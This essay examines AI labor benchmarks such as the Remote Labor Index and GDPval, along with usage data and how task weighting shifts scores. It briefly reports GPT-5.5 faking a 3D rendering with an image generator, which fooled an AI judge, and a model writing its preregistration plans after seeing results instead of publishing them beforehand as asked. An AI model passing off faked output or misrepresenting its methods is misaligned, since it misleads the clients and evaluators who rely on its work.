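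The formula assumes that the professional throws away a weak draft and starts again, which is pessimistic. It also assumes that the reviewer recognises bad work, and the formula omits the cost of catastrophic mistakes, both of which make it optimistic.

### Whole freelance projects

In *Remote Labor Index*, Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025) tested AI agents on 240 freelance projects, nearly all of which professionals had already completed. The projects include architecture, product design, animation, audio production and data analysis. The median project took 11.5 hours and cost $200. An agent gets the brief and the client's files, and three people judge whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the professional's. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass.

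When the benchmark came out in October 2025, the best agent, Manus, had an automation rate of 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* gives 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)* lists no higher score. (Import AI (2026) and The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs* give a slightly higher figure for the same model, 16.1%.)

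Scale Labs publishes no confidence intervals. The ones below treat the 240 projects as a random sample of similar work.

| Agent | Projects accepted | Automation rate | 95% interval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Manus | 6 | 2.5% | 1.2% to 5.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 10 | 4.2% | 2.3% to 7.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 15 | 6.3% | 3.8% to 10.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 20 | 8.3% | 5.5% to 12.5% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 38 | 15.8% | 11.8% to 21.0% |

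The rise from Manus to Fable 5 is far too large to be chance, but the order of GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 depends on five projects. Better models account for only part of the rise, because the test conditions also changed. The original tests allowed $30 per project, while the newer ones allowed $50, or $150 for Fable 5. The newer agents could also use more than 30 professional programs and had a second agent that criticised their work until it approved the result or the money ran out. Nobody has published results for the older models under the new conditions.

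Evaluators agreed with each other 94.4% of the time in the first round, but this is weak evidence of reliability because nearly every project failed. Two people who each passed 3% of the projects at random would agree about 94% of the time. The researchers did audit the successes for one of their measures, and they expect agreement to fall as the AI's work improves.

An AI judge would be cheaper than human judges but less reliable. The Center for AI Safety calibrated one on earlier models, and it then gave GPT-5.5 a rate of 17.9%, almost three times the rate from human judges. In one architecture project, GPT-5.5 had used an image generator to fake a rendering of a bathroom, and its actual 3D model was crude. A judge has to open the 3D file and inspect the model to notice this. The AI judge still ranked the models in nearly the right order, so it can track relative progress but can't measure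 how much work AI can do.

### Why the two benchmarks give such different scores

GPT-5 had a success rate of 39% on GDPval but only 1.7% on the Remote Labor Index. Since the model is the same, the difference must come from the tasks, the grading or the harness.

The kind of work probably matters most. Mazeika and colleagues describe GDPval as testing tasks that many professions share, such as writing, web search and administration. The projects in their own test often require an agent to produce a video or a 3D model and inspect the result. Evaluators found poor quality in 45.6% of the AI's submissions, missing parts in 35.7% and corrupted files in 17.6%. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client had asked for eight minutes. The few successes were mostly in audio, images, report writing and code for charts.

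The freelance projects are also longer, but length is a weaker explanation. According to the Center for AI Safety, success on the Remote Labor Index doesn't fall as projects take humans longer. The models still can't transcribe music, which a skilled person can do quickly, but they finish in minutes some programming that would take a person hours. A time horizon would therefore be meaningless on this benchmark, as it nearly was for the written tasks that Mertens and colleagues studied.

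Both benchmarks leave out a lot of ordinary work. GDPval excludes tasks that depend on conversations, proprietary software or personal data, and the Remote Labor Index excludes projects that require talking to the client or working in a team. In *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, Brand and Burnham (2026) expect progress on such tests to go along with real usefulness, but warn that the tasks are so well defined and self-contained that even high scores wouldn't mean AI could take over whole professions.

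Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, points out that most emails take less than an hour to write and that AI can write a plausible one in seconds, yet people still write their own. To answer an email about a possible job or an earlier conversation, a system needs to know what the two people said before and what the recipient wants. A benchmark that supplies this context in the prompt tests how well the system writes, but not whether it can find the context itself.

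### Do benchmarks for each occupation add anything?

Testing every occupation with human experts would be very expensive. In *Economic Evaluations of Language Models*, Wan, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2026) estimate that GDPval's requests cost more than $500,000 to produce, though they have limited confidence in that figure. They had a language model play workers in 43 of GDPval's occupations and write 50 requests for each, for less than $1,000 in total. Another language model then judged the answers.

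Across ten models, scores on the new benchmarks had an average rank correlation of 0.67 with GDPval scores for the same occupations. In most comparisons, the new benchmarks predicted GDPval scores at least as well as general benchmarks did, although only seven of nine results were statistically significant. Tests written for an occupation therefore seem to add some information about performance in it, but ten models are too few to show how much.

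The models ranked in mostly the same order everywhere. The team also tested them on 143 work activities, using real requests from chatbot users. One model was clearly ahead in 37 of these activities, and in 35 of those 37 it was gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. This could mean that gpt-oss-120b was better at nearly everything, or that the AI judge scored it higher for its style. Zhu found that economic benchmarks form no separate factor, which also suggests that they mostly measure the same things as other benchmarks.

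The models' scores still differed more on some activities than on others, with the largest gaps in instructing and advising people and the smallest in checking things and keeping records. A benchmark made up mainly of record-keeping tasks could therefore miss progress that people asking for advice would notice.

### What people use AI for

Usage data show which tasks people choose to give to AI. Anthropic's Economic Index sorts conversations with Claude by the work tasks they resemble, using the US government's catalogue of occupations. Wan and colleagues report that its January 2026 edition covers only 17.2% of the tasks in the catalogue, because the others had too few conversations or users to be included. The most frequent activities were modifying software to improve its performance and tutoring students.

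People may make little use of AI even for tasks it could help with. Wan and colleagues had a language model play a worker, break each task into steps and estimate how much time a chatbot would save. It predicted time savings of at least a quarter for 7,159 tasks, but people used Claude little or not at all for 79.4% of these. Physical work was the most common obstacle to saving time in the simulation. Privacy rules and proprietary systems, which better models would not remove, were also obstacles for many tasks.

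The simulation depends on a model's guesses about other people's jobs, so the size of the gap is uncertain. Dividing tasks into steps appears to prevent some overestimates. For taking restaurant reservations, a simpler method predicted time savings of 80% to 100%, while the step-by-step method predicted at most 25%. The lower estimate reflects that a chatbot can't do much without access to the restaurant's phone and booking system.

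Use also depends on who the customers are. Programmers may choose Claude because it is good at code, because their employer pays for it, or because it works inside their usual tools. Only the first reason reflects ability. A model could become much better at bookkeeping without accountants using it more if they aren't allowed to upload their clients' records.

Changes in shares are particularly easy to misread. Suppose people have 40 conversations about code and 60 about other things, and a year later they have 80 about code and 180 about other things. Coding's share has fallen from 40% to 31%, although the number of coding conversations has doubled. The model may have become better at code, and the new users may want help with other things.

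OpenAI's *Work at the Frontier*, a November 2026 study with the freelance platform Upwork, finds that clients are asking for different services and new combinations of skills, and that AI-related projects have larger budgets and take more hours. The Remote Labor Index uses a fixed set of 240 projects so that scores remain comparable, but those projects may gradually become less typical of what clients buy.

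### From simple errors to failures of judgement

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from a 2023 experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues with 758 management consultants. On tasks GPT-4 could do well, consultants who used it did better than those who didn't. On a task the researchers chose because GPT-4 couldn't do it well, those who used it gave worse answers. The consultants couldn't easily tell the two kinds of task apart, because the model's answers sounded equally confident on both.

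By November 2026, Mollick thought the gaps had become harder to describe. In his newsletter, One Useful Thing, he calls Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" an artificial general intelligence, by which he means an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer. He no longer sees simple errors as the main problem, but thinks the model still falls short in taste, judgement and noticing its own faults.

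He asked the model to recreate a famously hard literature course that the poet W. H. Auden taught in 1941, and to make it fun. The first version was accurate but joyless, and the next was a childish game in which the reader rang bells. Each time, the model fixed the problem within minutes after he pointed it out, but it hadn't detected the problem without help.

The model's research paper on company registration fees had a clever design, and Mollick rated it above what he would expect from second-year doctoral students. But it was 182 pages long, because the model added a new analysis in response to every criticism and never cut anything. Mollick had also asked the model to preregister the study, which means publishing the hypotheses and methods before seeing the results. Instead, the model kept the plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it had earlier results, a failure that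 readers would miss if they checked only the calculations.

Mollick's account describes one expert's experience with tasks he chose himself, and he didn't give people the same tasks for comparison. He found no major errors in the Auden course, and neither did other AI systems, but no human had fully checked the research paper. AI systems also still make simple mistakes in some fields. In the Center for AI Safety's published examples of a ring design, an advertisement and a floor plan, none of Fable 5's work was good enough for a client. Fable 5.2 is newer, so it might do better.

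A test scored against an answer key would miss most of the faults Mollick describes. GDPval's experts can mark down a dull or bloated report, so their comparisons become more useful as models stop making obvious mistakes. But graders who spend an hour on each comparison may not notice that a model wrote its research plan after seeing the results.

### Weighting by use, wages or difficulty

A single score for "work" depends on how much each task counts, just as an average of coding and computer use does. The table shows an imaginary system before and after an upgrade, with three sets of weights.

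| Task | Success before | Success after | Weight by use | Weight by wages | Weight by difficulty |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Drafting emails | 80% | 85% | 70% | 20% | 10% |
| Financial analysis | 40% | 70% | 25% | 60% | 30% |
| 3D design | 5% | 15% | 5% | 20% | 60% |

The measured gain from the same upgrade depends on the weighting. Weighted by use, the average rises from 66% to 78%, or about 12 points. Weighted by wages, it rises from 41% to 62%, or 21 points. Weighted by difficulty, it rises from 23% to 38.5%, or 15.5 points.

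On the Remote Labor Index, weighting projects by their dollar value instead of counting them equally has already changed a ranking. In the first results, Grok 4 had a higher automation rate than GPT-5, with five completed projects to GPT-5's four, but GPT-5 earned more, with $1,180 to Grok 4's $858. Manus completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the available money, because the projects it completed were cheaper than average. With so few completed projects, one expensive project can reverse the order of two systems.

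Weighting tasks by how often people use AI for them suits a company that wants to know whether an upgrade will help its current customers. Such weights are a poor guide to what AI might do next, because people rarely give a system tasks it can't do. If 3D design makes up 1% of use, a system that went from failing every 3D design task to completing them all would gain only one point.

Wages are more useful for estimating how much paid work AI could affect. GDPval's equal weights don't measure this, because each occupation has five published tasks regardless of how many people work in it. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) instead weights occupations by their sector's share of US output and their share of employment within that sector. It doesn't also weight them by total wages, because wages already determine each task's dollar value and would be counted twice. Wages measure what human work costs now,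 so if AI makes a service much cheaper, the old wage will overstate what customers pay for it.

Researchers who want to see whether systems can do something new should give difficult tasks more weight, because scores on easy tasks soon stop rising. They first have to decide whether to measure difficulty for humans or for AI systems. The time people take to complete a task is a reasonable guide to difficulty in software but not on the Remote Labor Index, and weights based on AI failure rates change whenever a new model comes out.

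Maths and coding make up 39.7% of benchmarking effort but only 3.5% of US jobs, according to figures that Wan and colleagues cite. That emphasis on maths and coding may suit someone forecasting how soon AI will speed up AI research. A government planning retraining programmes would need benchmarks weighted more like actual employment. An employer choosing a system would do best to test it on a sample of its own work, weighting each mistake by what it would cost.
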